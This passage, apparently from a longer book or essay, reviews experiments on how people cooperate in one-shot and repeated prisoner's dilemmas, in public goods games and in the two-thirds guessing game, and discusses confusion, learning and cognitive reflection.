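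In the first of their two main experiments, they recruited 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Everyone played eight different prisoner's dilemmas, anonymously and for money. The researchers labelled the options A and B, and participants could enter a choice only after correctly answering eight questions about who would earn what. Participants learned what their partners had done only at the end, so no choice could influence a later one. The computer then picked one game at random, and the researchers paid each pair for it. Students earned £4.79 on average. In the second main experiment, 1,609 online workers each played one of the same eight games.

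One of the games had these payoffs, in points that the researchers converted into money, with your own payoff first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 500, 500 | 90, 600 |
| **You defect** | 600, 90 | 200, 200 |

Defecting earns 100 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 110 more if the other player defects. Even so, 49% of the students cooperated, as did 59% of the online workers who played all eight games and 61% of those who played only this one. In the harshest game, a lone defector got 800 points and a lone cooperator got 40, while two defectors got 400 each and two cooperators got 500 each. In that game, 28% of the students cooperated, compared with 42% of the workers who played all eight games and 53% of those who played only that one. Across the eight games, cooperation ranged from 28 to 49% among students,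 from 40 to 60% among workers who played every game, and from 47 to 64% among workers who played one.

### Which payoffs matter

Gächter and colleagues built the eight games so that they could change one incentive at a time. They varied how much two cooperators gain over two defectors, how much a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (temptation), and how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector (risk). Averaging their results over the four games on each side of a comparison gives this picture for joint gain and temptation:

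| | Students | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection pays 200 (large joint gain) | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| Mutual defection pays 400 (small joint gain) | 32% | 46% | 52% |
| Lone defector gets 600 (low temptation) | 41% | 54% | 56% |
| Lone defector gets 800 (high temptation) | 33% | 44% | 55% |

People in every group cooperated more when the joint gain was larger. Greater temptation to defect reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points among people who played all eight games and had practically no effect on people who played one. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice 800 points when they have just seen a game with 600, while people who see only one game have nothing to compare it with. If so, many beginners don't think much about what they could gain by defecting until something draws their attention to it.

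A player who wants only money should defect in all eight games, whatever the size of the payoffs, because defecting always pays more. A quarter of the students did so. A player who is kind whatever it costs should cooperate in all eight, and 8% of the students did that. The other 67% switched, cooperating in some games and defecting in others. Among the online workers, 17% always defected, 13% always cooperated and 70% switched.

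Some of the switching was noise. At least 37% of the students cooperated in one game and then defected in another that differed only in being less risky, which is hard to justify whatever they wanted. About 30% made the same kind of reversal when only the temptation was lower, and about 30% when only the joint gain was higher. But random choices alone would not make average cooperation rise with the joint gain, so the students were responding to the payoffs in some way.

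A fixed, moderate concern for the other person is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a player values each point her partner gets at half a point of her own. In the game set out above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 750 to her (500 plus half of 500) and defecting is worth 645 (600 plus half of 90). Against a defector, cooperating is worth 390 and defecting 300, so she cooperates in either case. In the harshest game, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 750 and defecting 820. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 440 and defecting 600, so she defects in either case. She would count as a switcher although her values never changed. She has a dominant strategy in both games, so she never needs to predict what her partner will do. Sensitivity to payoffs is therefore evidence against pure selfishness and unconditional kindness, but not evidence of game-theoretic reasoning.

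To look for something closer to such reasoning, the researchers asked participants how likely they thought the other player was to cooperate. Students who put this likelihood ten percentage points higher were about six points more likely to cooperate themselves. A conditional cooperator has reason to base her choice on this expectation, but someone who wants only money does not. The choice could also influence the expectation, since a person who has decided to cooperate may assume that others are like her.

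The expectations of people who played a single game are even harder to attribute to strategic thinking. Most of them seem to have expected the other player to choose whichever option was labeled A, regardless of the payoffs. The researchers doubt that people in one-shot games fully analyze the game strategically, and think it more likely that they compare how attractive the outcomes look.

It isn't clear how far the effect of joint gains extends beyond two players. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* describes experiments in which people made a single decision about contributing to a common pot. They did not contribute more when each contribution brought the group a higher return.

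### Older surveys and the question of risk

David Sally's 1995 survey of 37 studies, run between 1958 and 1992, found an average cooperation rate of 47.4%. The rates ranged from 5% to 96.9%, so the average predicts the result of any particular experiment poorly. The studies differed in their payoffs and in whether players could talk to each other, among other things.

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, tried to explain some of this variation by comparing 96 prisoner's dilemma studies, which covered more than 3,500 participants. She found that risk best predicted cooperation in one-shot games, while temptation best predicted it in games that players repeated a known number of times. The one-shot result suggests that fear of exploitation does more than greed to keep strangers from cooperating. Many defectors would then resemble Amadae's assurance seeker, who is willing to stay silent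 but afraid of being the only one.

Gächter and colleagues re-examined Mengel's data and found that some of her 73 one-shot games were not strictly prisoner's dilemmas. In several, a player facing a defector earned as much by cooperating as by defecting. In two others, the player earned more by cooperating, so a selfish player who expected the other to defect should have cooperated. Low risk goes with cooperation in games like these simply because cooperating can be a selfish best reply.

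Mengel's index of risk is the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a defector. It is 0 if she gives up nothing and 1 if she ends up with nothing. An increase from 0 to 1 was associated with a drop in cooperation of about 26 percentage points in the full set of games, and 14 points when the seven games that weren't proper dilemmas were excluded.

Gächter and colleagues then removed another 30 games in which one cooperator and one defector together earned at least as much as two cooperators. In those games, a player who cares about the total may accept being the lone cooperator if she doesn't lose too much, so risk again matters. In the remaining 36 games, the drop was under 5 points and not statistically significant.

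The re-analysis covers so few games that its margin of error includes Mengel's original estimate, so it doesn't overturn her result on its own. The new experiments are better evidence. They raised the index from 0.55 to 0.90 while holding the measures of temptation and joint gain fixed, which should have cut cooperation by about nine percentage points if Mengel's estimate were right. Among the 1,609 people who played a single game, 56% cooperated when risk was low and 55% when it was high. Gächter and colleagues' explanation is that risk matters only to someone who expects the other player to defect, and most people who expect that want to defect anyway.

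*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) is the largest collection of results, combining 511 US studies conducted between 1956 and 2017 with 63,342 participants. It includes public goods games as well as prisoner's dilemmas, and repeated games as well as one-shot ones, so its figures don't isolate what people do in a single encounter. Cooperation rose slightly over the period. By the paper's estimate, a rate of 40% in 1956 would have become roughly 49% by 2017, and the year of a study accounted for only about 2% of the variation between results. When the analysis allowed the trend to change over time, one model showed a rise until 1999 and no change afterwards, and a more flexible model showed no reliable change in any period.

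Game theory spread through American universities during those same sixty years, and nearly all of the participants were college students. If its spread had made students in general less cooperative, the experiments should show some decline in cooperation. This is a weak test of Amadae's position, which concerns people who study the theory, and laboratory methods also changed over the period. But the lack of a decline counts against the broader idea that the theory has taught a whole culture to defect.

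Yuan and colleagues also found no difference in cooperation between games played for real money and games with imaginary payoffs. Participants cooperated more when the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection was larger relative to the full range of payoffs, as they did in the experiments with eight games.

### Cooperating when the other's choice is unknown

Counting cooperators says little about how they reached their decisions. The psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, came closer by varying what people knew. Their participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas without seeing any results along the way. In some games the experimenters told them that the other player had defected, in some that the other player had cooperated, and in the rest nothing at all. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014) gives the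 cooperation rates:

| What participants knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

Defecting is dominant because it earns a player more whether the other player cooperates or defects. Participants mostly defected when they knew the other player's choice. When they didn't know it, many failed to conclude that they should defect anyway.

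The statistician Leonard Savage called the general rule the sure-thing principle. A person who would make the same choice however an event turned out should make that choice without knowing the outcome. The principle doesn't require anyone to be selfish. A conditional cooperator can reasonably cooperate without knowing what her partner has done, because she hopes that her partner has cooperated. But then she should also cooperate when she learns that her partner has done so, and only 16% did.

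Group percentages can make people with consistent preferences look inconsistent. *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* (Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, 2025) gives an example about gambling. Suppose that half of a group would take a second bet only if they knew they had won the first, and the other half only if they knew they had lost it. Then half the group bets after a win, half bets after a loss, and nobody bets without knowing the first result, even though each member's preferences are consistent.

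They derive a test that avoids this trap. In the dilemma, anyone who follows the sure-thing principle and cooperates without knowing the other's choice must also cooperate in at least one of the two cases where the choice is known. The share who cooperate without knowing therefore can't be larger than the shares who cooperate in the two known cases added together. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, those two shares add up to 19%, but 37% cooperated without knowing. Sampling error aside, people must have broken the principle in at least 18% of cases.

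Shafir and Tversky explained this mainly by arguing that people look for a reason to choose, and that not knowing the other player's choice takes those reasons away. Hristova and Grinberg (2010) summarise the idea in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Someone who knows that the other player cooperated can defect to get the highest payoff, and someone who knows that the other player defected can defect to avoid the lowest payoff and to punish. Someone who doesn't know what the other player chose has no such reason readily available.

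A second explanation is that when people know the other player's choice, only their own decision is left open, so they think about their own payoff. When both choices are open, they look at the whole payoff table and see that mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection. This is close to Bacharach's account of when people start to think as "we".

Shafir and Tversky also proposed what they called quasi-magical thinking, in which people may act as if cooperating could make the other player cooperate, although they know it can't. This resembles the belief of Amadae's Platonic reasoner that two people in the same position must decide alike, but it doesn't rest on a philosophical argument.

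Hristova and Grinberg suspected a simpler cause, that people lose track when they have too many numbers to compare. They had 33 people play the same kind of dilemma against a computer, with either awkward payoffs (such as 106, 94, 41 and 32) or round ones (such as 100, 90, 40 and 30). With awkward payoffs, the cooperation rate was 27% when people didn't know the computer's move, 11% when they knew it had cooperated and 12% when they knew it had defected. With round payoffs, the rates were 20%, 16% and 6%. In a second experiment, the researchers also told 27 people that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session began, which should discourage quasi-magical thinking. With round payoffs, cooperation without knowing the move then fell to 14%, below the 16% rate when people knew the computer had cooperated.

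By Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's test, neither set of results with round numbers shows that anyone broke the sure-thing principle, since 20 is less than 22 and 14 is less than 26. The results with awkward numbers exceed the limit by only a few points, which means little in samples this small. Hristova and Grinberg's experiments therefore suggest that much of the effect comes from difficulty in processing the payoffs. They don't settle the matter, because people may feel differently about a computer than about a person, and only the three highest scorers got a reward.

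In a companion result about gambling, Tversky and Shafir reported that most people would repeat a bet if they knew they had won it, and most would if they knew they had lost it, but most would not if they didn't know the outcome. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt, by Ziano and colleagues in 2021. It did not reproduce this result, but it did reproduce another from the same paper, about paying to find out an outcome. The failure to reproduce the gambling result is a reason for some caution about the prisoner's dilemma result too, although the two tasks are different.

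If the finding holds, it is fairly direct evidence that untrained adults don't automatically use the simplest argument in game theory, but it doesn't show that they find the argument hard to learn. Hristova and Grinberg note that, according to Tversky and Shafir, the effect disappears once people realize what they would choose in each case.

### Giving money to a computer

A player's best choice is harder to see in a public goods game than in a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have argued for years about how many contributors realize that a player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do.

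Experimenters often use a method from Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr to find out how people respond to what others give. Participants state in advance how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. About half give more when the others give more, and researchers call them conditional cooperators. Researchers usually interpret this behavior as concern for fairness.

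In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tried the method on people whose group-mates were computers. Nobody else could benefit from what the participants gave, so they had no reason to give out of fairness or generosity. They still divided into the same types as people who play with other humans. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half counted as conditional cooperators, even though they had answered questions meant to check that they understood the instructions, and that the conditional cooperators were more likely than the free riders to misunderstand the game. This suggests that many supposedly fair-minded people wrongly think they will earn more money by matching the others' contributions.

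Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, defended the older interpretation. They repeated the experiment with a stricter quiz, which participants had to answer correctly before continuing. By their measure, only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other misunderstood the game. They concluded that social preferences play a crucial part in what people give to other humans, and that people who give to computers may mainly be following a social norm. The second suggestion resembles Binmore's point about the jackdaw on the marble table. Someone used to matching others' contributions may do so even where it makes no sense, while still understanding the arithmetic.

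Two letters objected. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, wrote that Wang and colleagues had credited their better instructions with reducing confusion but had not compared them with the older, shorter ones. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of participants in the second study still answered Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West's question incorrectly after passing the quiz. They also cited an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a question much like Wang and colleagues', again after a quiz.

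The gap between 4% and 74% comes from how the two questions were worded. Wang and colleagues told participants that the others had contributed 30 units and asked how much a player should give to earn the most in a one-shot game. The 2016 question was whether the amount that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others give. Anyone who fully understands the game should answer both correctly. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people who fail the 2016 question believe their own choice can influence the others within the same round, which would be quasi-magical thinking except that these people really believe it.

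The pattern also resembles Shafir and Tversky's results. Most people see that keeping the money earns them more when they know exactly what the others have done, but far fewer see that this is true whatever the others do. The parallel isn't exact, because Shafir and Tversky measured choices rather than quiz answers, but in both experiments people seem to have trouble getting from particular cases to a general conclusion.

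Wang and colleagues answered both letters, arguing in *Reply to Strømland et al.* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't show how much confusion there was in the older ones.

The best argument on their side comes from *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023). The researchers told some participants which strategy would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most. If contributors were simply making a mistake about their own interests, this should have corrected many of them. It made no statistically significant difference to the amounts people said they would give in response to others or to what they gave over repeated rounds. So there is good evidence both that many contributors don't understand the game and that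 telling them the answer doesn't stop them from contributing. A confused person may still have generous motives, and confusion may explain less of their giving than Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West thought.

People who contribute by mistake should give less as they see what it costs them, and contributions do usually fall when a group plays for several rounds. But they would also fall if conditional cooperators grew tired of supporting free riders. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, noted that experimenters normally show players both what the others gave and what they themselves earned, so the two explanations can't be told apart. They separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 Swiss participants and concluded that learning from one's own earnings mattered more. Burton-Chellew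 and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached the same conclusion from the rate of decline in 237 published games. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had only limited information, and found that simple learning could not reproduce the changes in contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

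## Repeated dilemmas: learning with experience and playing a known computer program

In the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, in January 1950, Dresher and Flood asked the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams to play the game a hundred times in a row. According to *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004), Dresher and Flood wanted to show that Nash's new concept of equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour well. It predicted poorly in this case, as Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78, even though either player could earn more in any single round by defecting.

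When both men cooperated, Williams got 1 and Alchian only 0.5. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, this annoyed Alchian, who occasionally defected, and Williams retaliated in the following round. Both kept a log of their thoughts, and Williams called Alchian a "stinker" in his. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian then defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

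Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested modifying the theory to fit real behaviour better. Nash thought the experiment was a poor test of the theory of single games. He objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people make up one long game, in which rational behaviour can differ from rational behaviour in one round because a player who defects now may be punished for it later. This objection is fair but doesn't remove the whole difficulty, because both players knew when the game would end, and backward induction therefore recommends defection in all hundred rounds. They seem to have reasoned back only a round or two from the end.

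### When cooperation can pay

Repetition makes the dilemma a better test of game-theoretic reasoning, because the best choice now depends on how the other player will respond. Suppose that two people play for these points, with your own payoff first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 75, 75 | 15, 120 |
| **You defect** | 120, 15 | 30, 30 |

After each round there is a fixed chance, the continuation probability *δ*, that another round follows. Your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects for the rest of the game, whatever you do. Economists call this strategy grim trigger.

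Cooperating throughout earns you 75 + 75*δ* + 75*δ*² + … on average, or 75/(1 − *δ*). Defecting from the start earns 120 once and 30 in every later round, or 120 + 30*δ*/(1 − *δ*) on average. Defecting gains you 45 points in the first round (120 instead of 75) but loses you 45 in each later round (30 instead of 75), so it earns more only if you expect fewer than one later round. The expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which equals 1 when *δ* is 0.5. Cooperating with this partner therefore earns more when the continuation probability exceeds 0.5.

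You don't know a real partner's strategy in advance. Suppose you think your partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, and you are choosing between the same two strategies. If your partner always defects, cooperating in the first round earns you 15 points instead of 30. After that you defect too and lose nothing more. If your partner plays grim trigger, you lose 45 points by cooperating in the first round but gain 45 in each later round. Since the two kinds of partner are equally likely, cooperating earns more on average if 45*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is greater than 45 + 15. This means *δ*/(1 − *δ*) must exceed 4/3, so the threshold for *δ* rises to 4/7, or about 0.57.

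Theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" above this second threshold. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium there, so a player has to guess what kind of partner she has, but the longer the game is expected to last, the less confident she needs to be. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a one-in-seven chance that her partner plays grim trigger is enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

### Learning over dozens of games

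Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people a lot of practice at this. Each of 266 students at New York University played between 23 and 77 repeated games for money, with a new, randomly chosen partner in each. The continuation probability was 0.5 or 0.75, and mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48 points, compared with 25 for mutual defection. Neither number changed during a session. One of the six combinations fell below both thresholds, two fell between them and three lay above both. The table shows how many people cooperated in the first round of a game, at the start of a session and after more than a hundred rounds of play:

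| | Games starting in rounds 1–10 of the session | Games starting in rounds 111–120 |
|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Between the thresholds | 31.4% | 22.5% |
| Above both thresholds | 46.5% | 70.6% |

Cooperation nearly died out where it could not be an equilibrium, and on average it grew where it was risk dominant. Even so, in three of the nine sessions above both thresholds, fewer people cooperated at the end than at the beginning. The confidence a player needed in her partner explains more of the pattern. In the three combinations above both thresholds, cooperation was worthwhile if the chance of a grim-trigger partner was at least 38%, 27% or 16%. Over all games, first-round cooperation rates in these combinations were 39%, 61% and 85%, respectively.

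In their first game, the students hardly reacted to the continuation probability. When mutual cooperation was worth 32 points, 34% cooperated whether the game had an even chance or a three-in-four chance of continuing. When it was worth 40, 54% cooperated at the even chance and only 37% at the three-in-four chance, the opposite of what game theory predicts.

This is typical of beginners. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. From these they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with the payoffs that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had used in a 1978 experiment, the first to end games at random:

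| Continuation probability | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

A long future raises cooperation by about 14 percentage points among novices and 61 points among people playing for the fifteenth time. The last row is based on fewer than half of the participants, because many experiments stopped earlier, but the change is already visible by the seventh game. One or both of the researchers who conducted the survey had worked on 40% of the papers, but the main results hold without those papers.

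The survey also found a lot of variation that the thresholds don't explain. For example, three sets of payoffs with a continuation probability of 0.875 were all above both thresholds, but by the seventh game, 86% of people were cooperating in the first round under one of them and only 30% and 35% under the other two. Those two had either a much larger temptation to defect or a much larger loss from being the only cooperator. These results are strong evidence against the assumption economists often make that people will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

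People learn from practice, but it is harder to establish what they learn. In the 2011 experiment, a student whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, depending on the payoffs. A long previous game also made cooperation more likely in most conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette read this as people revising their estimates of how cooperative others are and how long games last, which would be fairly good game-theoretic reasoning. But the same pattern could come from people who just repeat whatever earned well last time, since cooperating with a cooperator for many rounds earns well. Late in the sessions, two simple strategies described about 80% of the play. One was always defecting, and the other was "tit for tat" (cooperating first, then copying the partner's previous move). Neither requires much calculation once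 a player has settled on it.

### When everyone knows which round is the last

Dal Bó found in 2005 that experienced players cooperate less in games with a known last round than in games of the same average length that end at random. But for decades experimenters disagreed about whether practice brings people closer to the backward induction solution. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that players began defecting earlier as they gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller reported in 1993 that players began defecting later.

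In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) explained how both reports could be accurate. They re-analysed five older experiments and ran a new one in New York. In the new experiment, people played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. Some groups had mild payoffs. Others had harsh ones, which meant they had more to gain from defecting and more to lose from cooperating when their partner defected.

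Beginners switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting within a game. With practice they settled on what the researchers call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates as long as the partner does, up to some chosen round, and defects from then on. This change usually raises cooperation in the early rounds. Meanwhile, players who already have a threshold move it earlier. If your partner plans to defect from round seven, you do best to defect from round six, and a partner who foresees that does best to defect from round five. The rise in early cooperation can hide the move to earlier thresholds for a long time, especially in longer games.

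In the eight-round game with mild payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% and was still not falling in the thirtieth game. Cooperation dwindled first in the last round, then in the round before it, and then in the one before that. During the first five games, cooperation held up for six rounds before it dropped. During the last five, it held up for four or five, so about 25 games of practice had made the drop come a round or two earlier. When the researchers simulated much longer experience, using learning rules fitted to each player, cooperation kept declining but did not always become negligible.

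People apparently cooperate more in longer games because there is more to gain from cooperating. Many researchers had assumed that the reason was the extra steps of backward induction. Embrey and colleagues tested this by choosing payoffs so that, in both the harsh eight-round game and the mild four-round game, a player needed to be roughly 40% confident in her partner for conditional cooperation to beat constant defection. If the extra steps were the reason, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation. First-round cooperation mostly stayed between 40 and 60% in both games, with no significant difference between them.

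Defection gradually started earlier in the game, roughly as it would if players kept adjusting to their recent partners and tried each time to defect one round before their next partner did. Alchian and Williams ended their hundred rounds in much the same way, though they had no previous games to learn from.

### Playing a program that never forgives

In games between people, someone who departs from the theory may be kind or may have guessed wrong about her partner. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, largely removed both explanations by having people play a computer program that they knew would play grim trigger. The instructions explained the rule, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. During play, the screen showed the continuation probability and the computer's upcoming move.

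Here the player only has to find the best reply, which is half of game-theoretic reasoning. She needn't predict her partner, because the experimenters have done that for her, and there is no second equilibrium to consider. With the payoffs used above (75, 30, 120 and 15 points), the best policy is to cooperate in every round when the continuation probability is above 0.5 and to defect in every round when it is below. Risk aversion hardly changes this. At a probability of 0.67, only someone with an implausibly strong dislike of risk should prefer to defect.

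The researchers chose grim trigger over tit for tat because it makes mistakes easy to recognise. Against tit for tat, a player who has defected may sensibly return to cooperating to get the partner to cooperate again. Against grim trigger, returning to cooperation can never help, because it earns 15 points instead of 30 and the computer goes on defecting.

The first two groups were 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, whom the experimenters supervised over Zoom in late 2020, and 149 online workers. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7, in a mixed order. In 2025 another 101 Irvine students played longer games in the laboratory, with continuation probabilities of up to 0.85. They played the four games at each probability in a row. Participants earned a cent for each point they scored in six randomly chosen games.

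| | Students, online | Online workers | Students, in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the best choice every time | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Did so in three or more games | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| Cooperated in round one when *δ* was 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Cooperated in round one at the highest *δ* (0.7, 0.7 and 0.85) | 76% | 74% | 78% |

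(The paper's introduction gives 40% for the third group in the second row, but the detailed results show that 40% is the share who never made this mistake.)

Perfect play is a strict standard, since someone who understood the game completely but pressed the wrong button 3% of the time would have less than a one-in-four chance of making 48 choices without an error. The rest of the distribution is more informative. About 90% of the people in the first two groups went against the best policy in at least seven of their 48 choices. In the third group, 86% of the students earned less than the 7,425 points they would have earned by always cooperating.

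Cooperating after having defected is the clearest mistake, because it loses money whatever the continuation probability. Some people may have slipped, and others may have wanted to check that the computer would do what the screen said. That could explain one or two instances, but not easily the quarter to a third of participants who did it in several games. The mistake became less common with practice but never disappeared. One student in the third group made it in ten games. In a game that lasted 15 rounds, the student cooperated twice, defected three times and then switched back and forth, earning 555 points instead of the 1,125 that cooperating throughout would have earned.

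People still responded to the incentives. First-round cooperation rose steeply with the continuation probability in all three groups. In the first group of students it rose from 10 to 76%, a much larger increase than in games between people. Duffy and colleagues calculate from the survey data that, over the same range of probabilities, cooperation would rise only from about 46 to 56% between inexperienced people, and from 16 to 63% between people who had played 25 games. They attribute the difference to the known strategy, because players who know it don't have to guess about each other.

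Some of the steep rise may also come from their participants comparing continuation probabilities. They saw a list of all six before they began and then moved from one to another, while most people in the older experiments saw a single probability all session. In the one-shot experiments by Gächter and colleagues, the temptation to defect mattered only to people who had several games to compare, and the continuation probability may work the same way.

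The best policy is never to cooperate when the continuation probability is below 0.5 and always to cooperate when it is above 0.5. Students' cooperation instead rose gradually with the probability. At 0.4, more than half of the first two groups opened by cooperating, as did nearly half of the third. This mistake loses few points, since cooperating throughout earns 125 on average and defecting earns 140. But the size of the loss doesn't explain everything. About a quarter of the students defected at 0.7, where defecting from the start loses 60 points on average, while only a tenth cooperated at 0.1, where cooperating throughout loses 40.

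Practice helped less than the earlier experiments might suggest. Between the first 12 games and the last 12, the share of best choices rose from 64 to 66% among the first group of students and from 59 to 62% among the online workers. It rose more in the third group, from 52 to 64%, although the order of the games makes that figure hard to interpret. Dal Bó and Fréchette's students had adapted much more, in sessions where the payoffs and the continuation probability never changed. People may be good at learning what works in one fixed situation but poor at extracting a rule they could apply when the situation changes. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, since only Dal Bó and Fréchette's students had human partners, and their sessions were mostly longer.

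### Betting on the last round

Many participants also cooperated for a few rounds and then defected for the rest of the game, apparently because they thought it was about to end. Duffy and colleagues, who had not expected this, call it end-timing. It would be the ideal strategy for someone who knew which round was last, since defecting only in that round earns 120 points instead of 75 and escapes punishment.

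Players could not know when the game would end. The continuation probability is the same after ten rounds as after one, so if cooperating was the better choice at the start, it still is. People who think an ending is "due" are committing the gambler's fallacy, like someone who expects red at roulette after a run of black. One student in the third group cooperated for five rounds of a game with a continuation probability of 0.85 and then defected. The game went on for another nine rounds, and the student earned 765 points instead of the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned.

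In the shorter games played by the first two groups, the bet sometimes succeeded. Roughly one in six participants earned at least as much as the best policy would have, although almost none of them had followed it. Such luck reinforces the wrong strategy, and end-timing did become more common with practice, rising from 10% to 14% of games among the first group of students and from 8% to 12% among the online workers. Nobody in the third group, whose games were longer and more variable, beat the best policy.

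End-timing looks much like the threshold strategies that Embrey and colleagues found in games of known length, where defecting near the end makes sense. Perhaps people carry over a tactic that suits most of their repeated dealings, which do have a foreseeable end. End-timing also complicates the interpretation of earlier experiments. When cooperation breaks down in a game that ends at random, researchers have usually supposed that one player stopped trusting the other, but some players may only have been guessing when the last round would come.

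### Test scores and intelligence

Duffy and colleagues gave everyone seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the first two groups, people with higher scores earned more and cooperated less often after defecting. They did not cooperate more or less overall, but their cooperation depended more on the continuation probability. Among online workers who got more than four questions right, cooperation was 63 percentage points more likely at a continuation probability of 0.7 than at 0.1, compared with 33 points among those who got four or fewer right. Among students, the corresponding differences were 73 and 62 points.

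To explain this, the researchers assume that a player's estimate of how much better cooperating is than defecting is a weighted average, *λs* + (1 − *λ*)*d*. Here *s* is what she works out about the game in front of her, with some error, and *d* is what cooperation usually brings her outside the laboratory. The more accurately she can work things out, the larger *λ* is. Someone who finds the game confusing therefore relies more on what she is used to, much as Binmore says novices do in a one-shot game. Before they began, students predicted that they would cooperate in 61% of first rounds and online workers predicted 67%, when the best policy was to cooperate in a third of them. Such high predictions make more sense if people were thinking of ordinary life than if they had worked out the game.

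The model also implies that personal traits should affect cooperation more among people with low scores. This was true of one trait, patience. Low scorers who described themselves as patient cooperated more, while patience made no reliable difference among high scorers. This evidence is weaker than the link between scores and earnings, because the researchers also tested eight other traits and demographic characteristics, and the effect of patience among the online workers was only marginal.

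Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had already linked intelligence to how people play against each other, in papers published in 2019 and 2022. Duffy and colleagues report that more intelligent players in those games cooperated more, made fewer mistakes and earned more. This seems at odds with the idea that clever people are the ones who see why they should defect. The two sets of results are consistent if intelligence helps people find the profitable choice, which is to defect in a short game and often to cooperate in a long one. Neither shows whether the skill is innate or learned, since schooling and practice with puzzles can also raise test scores.

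Mistakes are harder to identify when both players are human, because each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Proto and colleagues treated defecting straight after a round of mutual cooperation as an error in carrying out a strategy. The computer experiment suggests that some of these defections are deliberate bets that the round will be the last. High scorers in the first two groups cooperated less as a game went on, while low scorers showed no consistent change, so the people who make such bets may be the more reflective ones.

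## Guessing games and chess masters: how far ahead adults reason

Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may be kind, confused or making a shrewd guess about their partner. Kindness is much less likely to explain people's choices in the guessing game, where everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize.

If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they all work that out and pick 33, the best guess is 22. If they all pick 22, it is 15, and so on towards 0. Economists count these replies as steps of reasoning, so a guess of 33 takes one step and a guess of 22 takes two. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because at any higher average the people with the highest guesses would do better to lower them. But 0 usually loses unless most of the others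 also choose very low numbers, so a good player has to predict what the others will guess.

### What people guess

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this game in four groups. Another 48 people played a version in which the target was half the average. Each group played four rounds. After each round, the experimenter wrote all the guesses on a blackboard and paid the winner 20 German marks, about $13.

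In the first round of the two-thirds game, the average guess was 37. Nobody in either version chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. About 10% of the people in the two-thirds game chose a number above 67, even though two-thirds of the average can never be more than 67. Nearly half of all guesses were close to the numbers that one or two steps of reasoning would produce, with few in between, and at most a tenth matched three steps or more. Guesses were lower when the target was half the average, so people weren't just picking numbers they liked.

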